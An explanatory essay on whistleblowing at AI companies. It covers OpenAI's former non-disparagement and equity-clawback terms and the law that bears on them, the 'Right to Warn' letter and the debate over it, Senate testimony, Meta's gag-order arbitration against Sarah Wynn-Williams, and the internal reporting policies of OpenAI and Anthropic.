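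The seven-day deadline alone was probably lawful. California requires employers to give departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer about an exit agreement, and seven calendar days normally contain exactly five. Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider waiving age discrimination claims, and OpenAI's standard release included such a waiver. Unless the company gave older staff a different version, their waiver would have been invalid, but that would not have invalidated the non-disparagement clause.

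Courts also expect anyone who wants to cancel a contract to act promptly and return what they received under it. A researcher who signed in 2021, kept her units and stayed quiet until 2024 would have found it hard to plead duress.

### Delaware's view of forfeiture

OpenAI's position would have been stronger in a dispute only about the units. The Delaware Supreme Court opened its decision in *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024), issued four months before OpenAI's terms became public, by remarking that some might call the state's regard for freedom of contract "reverential".

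Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm, paid departing partners part of their money over four years, on condition that they did not compete with it. Six partners resigned in 2010 and 2011 and joined competitors within a year. The firm withheld between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million from each. Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the condition was an unreasonable restraint of trade, much like a ban on working for a competitor. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. The partners had been free to compete and had only forfeited money by doing so, so the court saw no need to ask whether the forfeiture was reasonable. It said courts should enforce such agreements between sophisticated parties "absent unconscionability, bad faith, or other extraordinary circumstances."

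The judges relied partly on a Delaware statute that lets partnership agreements include penalties and forfeitures that would be unenforceable in an ordinary contract. A matching provision covers limited liability companies, and Aestas was one. One dispute in the case was very similar to OpenAI's. Cantor Fitzgerald had withheld a further payment from one of the six, Brad Ainslie, because he declined to sign a release of his claims. The Court of Chancery let the firm keep that money, and he did not appeal.

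The partners had also promised not to disparage the firm to the media, and breaking that promise carried the same forfeiture. The Supreme Court based its decision only on competition and did not say whether a partner could lose money for criticizing the firm.

In *LKQ v. Rutledge*, in December 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court extended the ruling beyond partnerships to shares that a company had promised its staff. Debevoise (2024) notes that the decision covers benefits the company has already paid out and employees who are not highly paid executives. The federal appeals court that had asked the Delaware court for guidance then followed the decision (opinion available from FindLaw).

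The judges in *LKQ* left open a possible exception, quoted in National Law Review's *The Delaware Supreme Court Suggests that Some Forfeiture-for-Competition Provisions May be Reviewed* (2025). A court might review a clawback "so extreme in duration and financial hardship" that an unsophisticated employee had no real choice. A lifelong restriction backed by the loss of 85% of a family's wealth, as in Kokotajlo's case, seems extreme on both counts. But OpenAI would have argued that a well-paid AI researcher was sophisticated, and the researcher might have had trouble disputing that.

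There are better reasons to doubt that courts would have enforced OpenAI's non-disparagement clause under these cases. Cantor Fitzgerald's partners could read every condition before they joined, whereas OpenAI's employees could not. As Debevoise points out, the Delaware doctrine also assumes that the employee left voluntarily, so it offers less support for taking equity from a researcher whom the company fired after she raised a concern.

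OpenAI's clause also went beyond making a departing employee's units conditional on her silence. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *An Overview of Recent Delaware Case* (2025), the Court of Chancery held in *Fortiline v. McCall* that the test is whether a term restricts the person or only makes a benefit conditional. The General Release restricted the employee because she promised to keep quiet, and OpenAI could seek an injunction to enforce that promise as well as take back her units.

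If the dispute had reached a California court under California law, these precedents would have counted for less. The Delaware judges list California among the states that do not automatically enforce forfeitures for competing. No court in either state's line of cases weighed a forfeiture against the public's interest in hearing about a danger, which is arguably weightier than a banker's freedom to change firms.

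OpenAI's power to choose who could sell in a tender offer was much harder to challenge in court. Excluding a critic would have broken no express promise to her, so she would have had to prove bad faith. Even if OpenAI had lost every argument about the non-disparagement clause, it could still have punished people for speaking by keeping them out of tender offers.

### Silencing terms that the law overrides

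Some limits on silencing terms apply no matter what an employee signs. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from impeding anyone who wants to tell the agency about a possible securities violation, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. That includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not need to show that the company silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering contractor KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, even though the agency knew of no employee the statement had stopped from reporting.

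In January 2024 J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million for making some clients sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency themselves. In a smaller case closer to OpenAI's, Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 in September 2023 over exit agreements that let former staff complain to government agencies but made them give up any financial reward for doing so.

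The rule protects communication with the SEC about securities law, so it would not protect a researcher who spoke to a newspaper. Building a dangerous model does not in itself violate securities law, but she could use the rule if her company, whether private or listed, had misled investors about its safety precautions.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 addresses a different fear, that reporting a problem means revealing a secret. It protects workers from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts. If they don't, they can still sue an employee who leaks secrets, but they can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act.

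The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover a warning about a lawful but dangerous AI experiment. It also refers to trade secret law, so an employer may still be able to sue for breach of contract.

California's limits on exit agreements go further because they also protect public statements. Under section 12964.5 of the state's Government Code, an exit agreement cannot stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A non-disparagement clause that restricts talk about working conditions must state that the employee may discuss any conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful. Clauses that break these rules are unenforceable. OpenAI's General Release made exceptions for information about sexual harassment or abuse and for rights that employees cannot waive, but it did not include the required statement. An arbitrator could well have refused to apply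 the clause to a former employee who described illegal conduct. The statute would have helped her much less if she had described only a lawful risk.

The National Labor Relations Board enforces federal law on workers' right to act together. In February 2023 it ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that a Michigan hospital had broken that law by offering eleven workers severance pay in return for broad promises of confidentiality and non-disparagement. The Board held that offering such terms was illegal even if nobody signed. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in September 2024 without endorsing the Board's broader reasoning. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to bring, withdrew the guidance interpreting the decision broadly. Neither step overruled the decision, but employees in 2026 have less reason than in 2023 to expect the Board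 to take up their case.

*McLaren Macomb* offers AI whistleblowers only limited protection. It does not cover most supervisors, and it concerns workers who act together over pay and working conditions. A lone researcher who warns the public about a model may not meet either condition. OpenAI's General Release expressly preserved these labour rights "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived by agreement". That wording might have helped the company before the Board, but an engineer would have learned very little from it about what she could say.

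### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, and on 1 July they wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to ask for an investigation. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public on 13 July. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up their right to whistleblower awards.

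The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, to inspect all its employment, severance and investor agreements that contained confidentiality terms, and to make it tell past and current employees about their right to report anonymously. Their lawyers also relied on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI whistleblowers file complaint with SEC on illegal NDAs*. Stephen Kohn, one of the lawyers, told The Washington Post that OpenAI had threatened staff with "severe sanctions" for revealing company information and had not acknowledged that they could take it to the government.

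The charge about awards fits the General Release fairly well. OpenAI could have argued that employees were giving up only money from OpenAI, whereas the SEC pays awards out of its own fund, but Monolith's case suggests that the agency would not have been persuaded. The charge about consent fits less well. Paragraph 12 requires the chief operating officer's written permission before anyone reveals proprietary information, but other paragraphs allow employees to give information to any federal agency. The complaint also covered employment and severance agreements, which may have been stricter. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) calls the contracts "illegal", but the firm was advocating for its clients.

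OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. She did not address the waiver of awards in that statement. Removing the terms might not have satisfied the SEC, which had fined KBR even though KBR agreed to correct its wording.

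The staff of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against restrictive agreements for years, asked OpenAI for records twice in July. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman and requested answers by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to give information to federal authorities and whether the company had allowed it, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. Altman replied publicly the same day. In the part that Press Herald quotes, he said that OpenAI wanted employees to feel comfortable raising concerns and had voided the non-disparagement terms in May. This answered only the question about the agreements.

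Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint. The Washington Post could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation, which the agency does not normally confirm before it brings a case.

### Why a doubtful clause still silences people

Suppose a former employee holds $2 million of vested units, and a good lawyer tells her that the non-disparagement clause is probably void but that OpenAI has a 10% chance of winning. If OpenAI is certain to pursue her for speaking, her expected loss is $200,000 before legal fees. If publishing a critical post is worth $20,000 to her, the post is worth the risk only if her chance of losing is below 1%, and hardly any lawyer would give her that assurance about an untested contract.

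The expected loss also understates how much the risk matters to someone with few other savings. Economists often model caution about money by assuming that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, a family with $350,000 besides the units, roughly Kokotajlo's position, would give up about $400,000 to avoid a 10% chance of losing the units, which is twice the expected loss.

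Legal fees made this worse, because under the General Release each side paid half the cost of the arbitration and the loser normally paid the winner's lawyers. Parts of that arrangement might have been unenforceable under California law, but the employee would have needed a lawyer to establish that too.

OpenAI could include a clause of doubtful enforceability at little risk, because paragraph 18 provides that if a court strikes out one term, the rest survive. Regulators and private lawsuits can increase that risk. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer, won a $27 million settlement for Google employees in December 2023 over confidentiality agreements that they said blocked whistleblowing. But he told The Washington Post that employers are willing to risk such lawsuits because a leak can cost them far more.

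The best evidence on how people behave under unenforceable terms comes from non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor and which a few states, including California, refuse to enforce. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara (2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers. Those with a non-compete were less likely to change jobs, and more likely to avoid competitors when they did, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. They received about as many job offers as other workers, but they turned down offers from competitors and often gave the non-compete as a reason, even where it had no legal force. Workers who thought a lawsuit was likely were more inclined to refuse.

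The survey shows a correlation, and employers may give non-competes to people who would have stayed anyway, though the workers' own explanations make it less likely that this accounts for the entire correlation. Non-disparagement clauses may well deter people more effectively than non-competes do, because former employees usually lose no money by staying quiet about a company, whereas workers who obey a non-compete give up a better salary.

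In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr later found that many workers with unenforceable non-competes wrongly believed they were enforceable. Telling some of these workers the truth changed what they believed and what they said they would do, but some still counted the clause as a reason to refuse a job. A former OpenAI employee under the recursive clause was in a worse position, because she could not publish her agreement and ask whether it was valid.

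## What did the "Right to Warn" letter ask for, and what is said against it?

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce their non-disparagement terms, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four promises. The mildest would let employees criticise their company. The most ambitious, which has drawn most of the argument since then, would let them publish the company's confidential information as a last resort.

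Eleven signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. The other five former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, signed by name. Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there, also signed by name. Nanda was the only current employee of either company to do so. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

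For Nanda, at least, the letter was a request for a way to raise concerns, since he wrote that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, where he had worked before. In a statement reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he said he signed partly to make clear that the demands were not aimed only at OpenAI.

### The argument

The signatories argued that advanced AI carries serious risks, as the companies themselves accept. They listed deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction. They hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce these risks, but outsiders can't do much about dangers they don't know of. The companies hold most of the relevant information and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so the signatories did not expect all of them to share it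 voluntarily. They also did not think that special forms of corporate governance, such as OpenAI's nonprofit board, would be enough to overcome those incentives.

The "Right to Warn" letter argued that current and former employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account until governments could do so effectively. But confidentiality agreements let employees raise their concerns only with the company, ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal conduct, and some signatories feared retaliation. They concluded that the companies should free their employees to speak.

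The letter's argument depends on the lack of effective government oversight. A competent regulator would weaken the case for going to a newspaper and strengthen the case for going to that regulator. It is also a little odd to ask companies to restrain themselves if you don't trust them. Saunders answers in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the signatories were offering principles to guide future laws and policies, and that outsiders should be able to tell whether a company broadly respects them.

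Hilton made a narrower argument that should appeal even to people who think talk of extinction is far-fetched. AI companies publish safety commitments, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for managing dangerous capabilities in its models. The public has no good way to check whether a company keeps these commitments. If a team gets too little time to finish its safety tests, its members know that the company is breaking its word, but they can complain only to the company.

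### What the four promises would require

Saunders sorted the promises by the information each covers. He counts anything non-public as confidential, including internal discussions and safety measures that would not be useful to a competitor.

| Promise | What an employee could share | With whom | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | Opinions and public information | Anyone | The criticism must concern risks |
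| 2. An anonymous channel | Confidential information about a concern | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | The information must bear on the concern |
| 3. A culture of open criticism | Confidential information other than trade secrets and similar intellectual property | The same recipients and the public | The company's intellectual property stays protected |
| 4. No retaliation for public disclosure | Any confidential information about a concern | The public | Other processes have failed, or no adequate one exists |

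To keep the first promise, a company would have to stop using non-disparagement clauses against people who talk about risk. It also could not punish them by "hindering any vested economic benefit", a phrase broad enough to cover both clawbacks and exclusion from tender offers. It could still bar former staff from disparaging it on other subjects.

This promise may free people to criticize less than it seems to. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who now works at METR, signed the company's exit agreement and later sold her equity. In comments that thezvi collected, she said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought confidentiality agreements and informal pressure were bigger obstacles to criticism. For example, a company could become less willing to collaborate on research or make life harder for a critic's colleagues. Barnes is only one person, but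 if her experience is typical, dropping a non-disparagement clause could lead to very little new criticism.

Saunders imagines an anonymous channel that sends each report at the same time to every director, the relevant regulator and a technical expert in a government body with no regulatory powers, so that no single recipient could bury it. A phone line to one director who can tell who is calling would not qualify. The signatories wanted the process to be "verifiably anonymous", so that employees would not have to rely on the company's assurance. Anonymity may be impossible when only three people ran the test that a report describes. Saunders adds that the independent organisation could warn the public without revealing details, by saying that it had received several confidential concerns and believed the company was behaving irresponsibly.

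His example of open criticism is a company that encourages employees to post monthly about how their safety work is going, including the failures. If managers quietly reprimanded those who posted bad news, the company would be breaking its promise. The promise would not protect an employee who used her post to complain about her manager.

Saunders reads the third promise as letting employees tell the public about confidential matters other than intellectual property. For example, an employee could report that people at the company openly said they didn't care whether its systems made fair decisions. This reading is hard to reconcile with the fourth promise, in which the signatories accept that employees should raise concerns through a confidential process first, once a good one exists. A company that adopted all four promises would have to decide which of these two takes priority.

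### When an employee could go public

The fourth promise would let an employee go to the public straight away if her company had no adequate process, meaning one through which she could anonymously reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. If the company had such a process, she would need to try it first. In both cases she should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

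A hotline that reached only the company would fail this test. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to build an adequate process, since those that have one get the first chance to deal with a concern in private. According to thezvi, Saunders and Ziegler both said the letter's real goal was to create such a process, with the threat of public disclosure making companies take it seriously.

Saunders gives an example of a failed process that would excuse an employee for going to the press. A company's policy allows it 30 days to say how it will address a concern. An employee called Eve submits one, hears nothing in that time, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can. She would not have this excuse if she ignored the process and posted a rant on Twitter that gave away intellectual property.

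Most real disputes would probably fall between these two examples. Suppose the company replies on day 20 that it has looked into Eve's concern and considers the model safe, and Eve thinks the reply is wrong. The signatories did not say whether the process has then failed. If her disagreement is enough to make it a failure, she alone decides the outcome. If any reply counts as success, the company can end the matter with a form letter. The independent organisation could decide whether the company had examined the concern seriously, but the signatories did not give it that job.

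### Trust inside the company

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and also worried about the risks of advanced AI, called the letter a serious error. In posts that thezvi reprinted, he agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but he thought this version would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they saw fit. He argued that employees had always been free to discuss the chance of catastrophe in public, with company leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If employees claimed a right to disclose it, he said, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

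This objection is serious because safety staff who are shut out of meetings learn less about the dangers and have fewer chances to stop a bad launch. The damage would also be continuous, while a justified public disclosure might happen once in several years.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her out to discuss launches, knowing she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience answers only part of the objection, since people may welcome a colleague who argues against a launch in a meeting and still be wary of one who might describe the meeting to a reporter.

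However, Achiam overstates the trust that existed before the letter. OpenAI's non-disparagement clause shows that it wanted to prevent criticism as well as leaks. Companies can also damage trust themselves. After OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get someone fired, everyone is left guessing where the line is.

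Achiam suggested protecting only discussions of risk that contain no confidential material. That would keep the trust he values, but employees still could not reveal an unpublished test result. Neither he nor his critics had evidence of how much a right to disclose would reduce candour. A right with a fixed waiting period and list of recipients should reduce it less than a vague one, since colleagues could predict when someone might use it.

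### Leaks that cause harm

Achiam also warned that disclosing an AI company's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", even with good intentions. An employee trying to prove that a model can help someone make a biological weapon might publish the answers that would help. Evidence of weak security could show thieves how to get in.

A careful whistleblower can avoid some of this. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told the Senate that for long periods he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He described the problem in the past tense and without technical details, so he could inform senators without showing thieves how to exploit it. But a company can easily deny a warning with so little detail, which may tempt the employee to publish more.

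The danger is much smaller when the information goes to a regulator or an independent expert who must keep it secret. Toner (2024), who served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, recommended outside auditors for a similar reason in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*. She described them as a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency, because companies can show them confidential material without publishing it. The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer the anonymous channel to the press, but that preference doesn't help an employee whose company has no such channel.

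### Who decides what counts as a risk

The signatories did not define "risk-related". Saunders takes it to mean an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause harm in the future, and such an argument could be made about nearly any system. The employee would also be the first to judge whether the company's process was adequate, whether it had failed and how much she needed to reveal. One critic quoted by thezvi mocked the letter as claiming a right to leak confidential information whenever "the vibes are off".

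That is unfair to the signatories, who required employees to use an adequate process first and to limit what they reveal. But the four promises don't require the employee's fear to be reasonable, or even sincere, and adding that safeguard would have answered much of the criticism. Saunders conceded that the principles were not fully precise and that anyone applying them would need to work out the details. A company or legislature could add a test of reasonable belief, so that a court or arbitrator could later decide whether the employee had good grounds.

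thezvi supports the first three promises but thinks the fourth goes too far, and he doubts that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible. He would rather rely on conscience. If the danger is bad enough, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences, and others can choose to be lenient afterwards. He does think it reasonable to ask, at a minimum, that companies not sue such people or blacklist them.

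His approach would discourage frivolous leaks, and people might take a warning more seriously if the employee had given up her career to make it. But it would also silence employees who are just as worried and have less money. The public might not hear about a danger because the engineer who found it had no savings or had a sick child.

### Few concrete allegations

Several readers were disappointed by how little the signatories revealed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the New York Times article accompanying the letter. In the NZ Herald's version of the article, he said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the companies'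 shared safety board, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after finding out. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Toner later cited the episode to the Senate as a real breach, but she attributed it to public reporting.

In *The Open Letter*, Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, called it "baffling" that people who feared such serious harms had written about their contracts. He thought they should speak out and accept the risk, since people that capable would always find other work.

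Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories said so little. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, because someone with nothing to reveal could give the same explanation. The agreements also don't explain why, as Platformer complained, such letters contain surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice. The signatories could have described that without revealing secrets. Platformer still concluded that employees should be able to talk about the risks they see.

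Insiders may also know things that are hard to turn into an allegation. At the Senate hearing in September, Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tests its systems extensively before release, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but for her the question was how much testing is enough, who decides and what incentives they have. An employee who thinks her company spent two weeks on tests that needed two months has no scandal to expose, but her opinion could still be worth hearing.

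### How the companies replied

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She said employees could already raise concerns in several ways, including an anonymous integrity hotline. The Decoder's *Former and current employees of mostly OpenAI warn of risks* noted that OpenAI had just set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. Google declined to comment. Held neither accepted nor rejected the four promises in her statement, and the hotline did not address the complaint that employees could take their concerns only to the company. OpenAI has since published its policy on raising concerns.

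Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the signatories without pay. He urged companies to adopt the promises and called employees "an important line of safety defence". Bommasani and colleagues, who were advising legislators, cited the letter a year later when they set out options for protecting AI whistleblowers in California.

### The Senate hearing

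On 17 September 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from four people who had left AI companies or their boards: Saunders, Toner, the former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta. All four favoured more regulation, and no company testified.

Toner wrote that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Hawley reminded her that she had earlier said Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she was right, that is a good argument for letting employees contact directors without going through the chief executive.

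Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked the witnesses about whistleblowers. Saunders said that employees don't know which part of the government has the expertise to understand a particular concern or the power to act on it. He wanted Congress to name a point of contact. He also wanted legal protection for people who report a suspected harm or risk to society, even if they don't suspect anyone has broken the law.

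Mitchell said she had tried to learn on her own when whistleblowing is lawful and when it breaches a non-disclosure agreement. She wished there were an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions, and suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new recruits. Without that help, she said, "it's you and you alone" against a company with plenty of money and lawyers. The four promises would not have helped much with this, because employees need to know their rights before they can use them.

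Toner pointed out that even a well-informed employee might have to guess whether their concern was financial enough for the SEC to protect them. Harris told the senators that voluntary self-regulation does not work. When one company tries to act responsibly, he said, a less responsible competitor takes its place, so laws need to say "shall", not "may". He had watched industry lobbyists in California get legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute.

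## What do AI companies' exit terms and reporting policies say now?

AI companies have adopted parts of what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that let staff report dangers anonymously, and both say they have largely stopped using non-disparagement clauses. But Meta spent more than a year enforcing one against a former executive who wrote a book about the company.

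### Exit terms outside OpenAI

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity, but had put them into severance agreements by default and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had decided that the clauses conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. An employee who refused to sign Anthropic's severance agreement therefore risked losing her severance pay, whereas one who refused to sign OpenAI's release risked losing most of her savings.

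McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. A reader objected that the agreements he had seen clearly told people never to mention the clause. McCandlish replied that he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, only saying that everyone could now talk about having signed one. So Anthropic seems to have used recursive clauses too. McCandlish said Anthropic would not enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns, but would continue to honour mutual ones, as OpenAI does.

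In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies whether any of their agreements could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. The published answers suggest that Anthropic said no and that xAI did not answer. Google DeepMind appears to have said that its clauses limit only public disclosure and leave employees free to report internally or to regulators. OpenAI chose the same answer and added that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements.

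Google DeepMind's answer leaves open whether it uses non-disparagement clauses at all, because the question covered confidentiality clauses too.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the National Labor Relations Board ruled some of Meta's broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms illegal. Meta nevertheless enforced a separate agreement it had made in 2017.

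### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), worked there from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017. That September, she signed a severance agreement with non-disparagement and arbitration clauses. She says she had to sign it to be reimbursed for more than $300,000 in business expenses that the company had already approved. If Meta already owed her that money, it would not count as consideration for the agreement, though severance agreements usually include other payments.

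Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025. According to Fortune (2026), it alleges that Mark Zuckerberg and other executives behaved in cruel and disturbing ways, and that Zuckerberg tried to win favour with Chinese officials. Meta told KQED that the book mixed old claims with false accusations, and that the company had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior".

On 12 March 2025 an emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled for Meta without hearing from her. He found that Meta would probably win its claim and would suffer irreparable harm if he did not act at once. PPC Land reports that, according to her complaint, Meta had sent notice of the proceedings to an email address she had not used in years. A process server brought the order to her home in London the next day.

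The order forbade her to disparage Meta or its employees, even if she believed her comments were true, according to The Washington Times (2025). She also had to stop promoting the book and do what she could to halt its publication. The memoir became a bestseller anyway, so the order mainly stopped her from discussing it.

Meta is seeking $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each breach of her severance agreement. PPC Land reports that this is liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance for breaking a contract, and that Meta has asked for it in the main arbitration, which comes after the emergency ruling. In Slashdot's *Meta's UK Arbitration 'Threatens to Bankrupt' Facebook Whistleblower, Says Her Lawyer*, the British MP Louise Haigh describes it less precisely as a fine for each breach of the arbitrator's order. Twenty critical interviews would cost Wynn-Williams $1 million if Meta won.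 Meta also wants punitive damages and any book proceeds that came from the breaches, and in March 2026 it asked the arbitrator for a further $1,500 per violation.

On 31 May 2026 she sat silently through an hour-long panel at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, to avoid being accused of a breach. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court* quotes her as saying that Meta reads the order as covering even "private speech in my own home and with my own family". Her lawyer has said that he can't promote the book either.

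Sarah Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026. She asked the court to stop the arbitration and cancel the order, according to her lawyers' announcement, Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). She argues that she signed under duress, which Meta disputes, and that the order violates the First Amendment. The First Amendment argument may be harder to win, because the amendment normally restricts governments and Meta is a private company relying on a contract.

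Wynn-Williams's allegations concern the conduct of executives rather than the safety of an AI model, but an AI researcher who signed a similar agreement could face the same procedure. A former OpenAI employee would have had good arguments about consideration and duress, and Wynn-Williams may have them too. But an emergency arbitrator only needs to find that the company will probably win, and can do so before hearing from the other side. Wynn-Williams had been under the order for fifteen months when she asked a court to lift it.

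### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. The new policy (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes "AI Safety Concerns" from misconduct, which breaks a law or company policy or makes the workplace unsafe. AI Safety Concerns include any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, so employees can report a danger that breaks no law. They need only a reasonable belief that the concern deserves more attention. On this point the policy is broader than most whistleblower statutes.

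OpenAI promises much less, however, for a safety concern than for a misconduct report. For a misconduct report, it aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. An investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved, and for some types of complaint the company may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for it.

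Suppose a researcher reports that her team had two weeks for tests that needed two months. Compliance finds that the executives responsible knew this and approved the launch. It can then close the matter because the right people made an informed decision, even though she was objecting to the decision itself. It may also pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the researcher has no right to insist on that. The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted a channel that no manager could block in this way.

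Some cases could fall into either category. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who thinks executives knowingly broke the framework has reason to call the violation deliberate in her report, because that may get her an investigation.

OpenAI is clearer about reports to the government. Staff may go to any regulator, law enforcement agency or legislature, including Congress, without telling the company first. The policy links to the California attorney general's hotline and mentions reports of "potentially catastrophic safety issues".

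OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct and expects staff to report misconduct by their colleagues. When it announced the policy, OpenAI said confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, partly because of national security, unless the law protects the disclosure. An appendix for the European Union describes the limited cases in which the law there protects people who go public.

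OpenAI's list of outside authorities does not include independent evaluators. This omission mattered in October 2026, in the dispute over Korbak's contacts with METR.

The policy covers contractors and interns, but outside the European Union it does not mention former employees, the people OpenAI's exit terms had silenced. Its examples of retaliation do not include cancelling equity or excluding someone from a tender offer, though the general definition, "any adverse action", is probably wide enough to cover both for current staff.

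### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety framework

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025), a nonprofit that advises AI company insiders, launched a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had done so by then. Karl Koch, who co-wrote the article against self-regulation cited earlier, founded AIWI.

Anthropic published one of its whistleblowing policies in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits it with being the first AI company to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That may be a little generous, because a California law requiring large AI companies to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel was two weeks from taking effect. However, the law did not require them to publish a policy.

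Anthropic's reporting policy covers breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the first version, staff could report anonymously through an outside provider, NAVEX. Reports went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they were about Kaplan. Neither recipient would have offered much independence to an employee who thought the leadership as a whole was ignoring the framework.

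Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, adding more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This partly addresses Margaret Mitchell's complaint to the Senate that she had nobody to ask hypothetical questions, although employees may hesitate to ask their own employer. A separate, unpublished policy covers breaches of the law and of other company rules.

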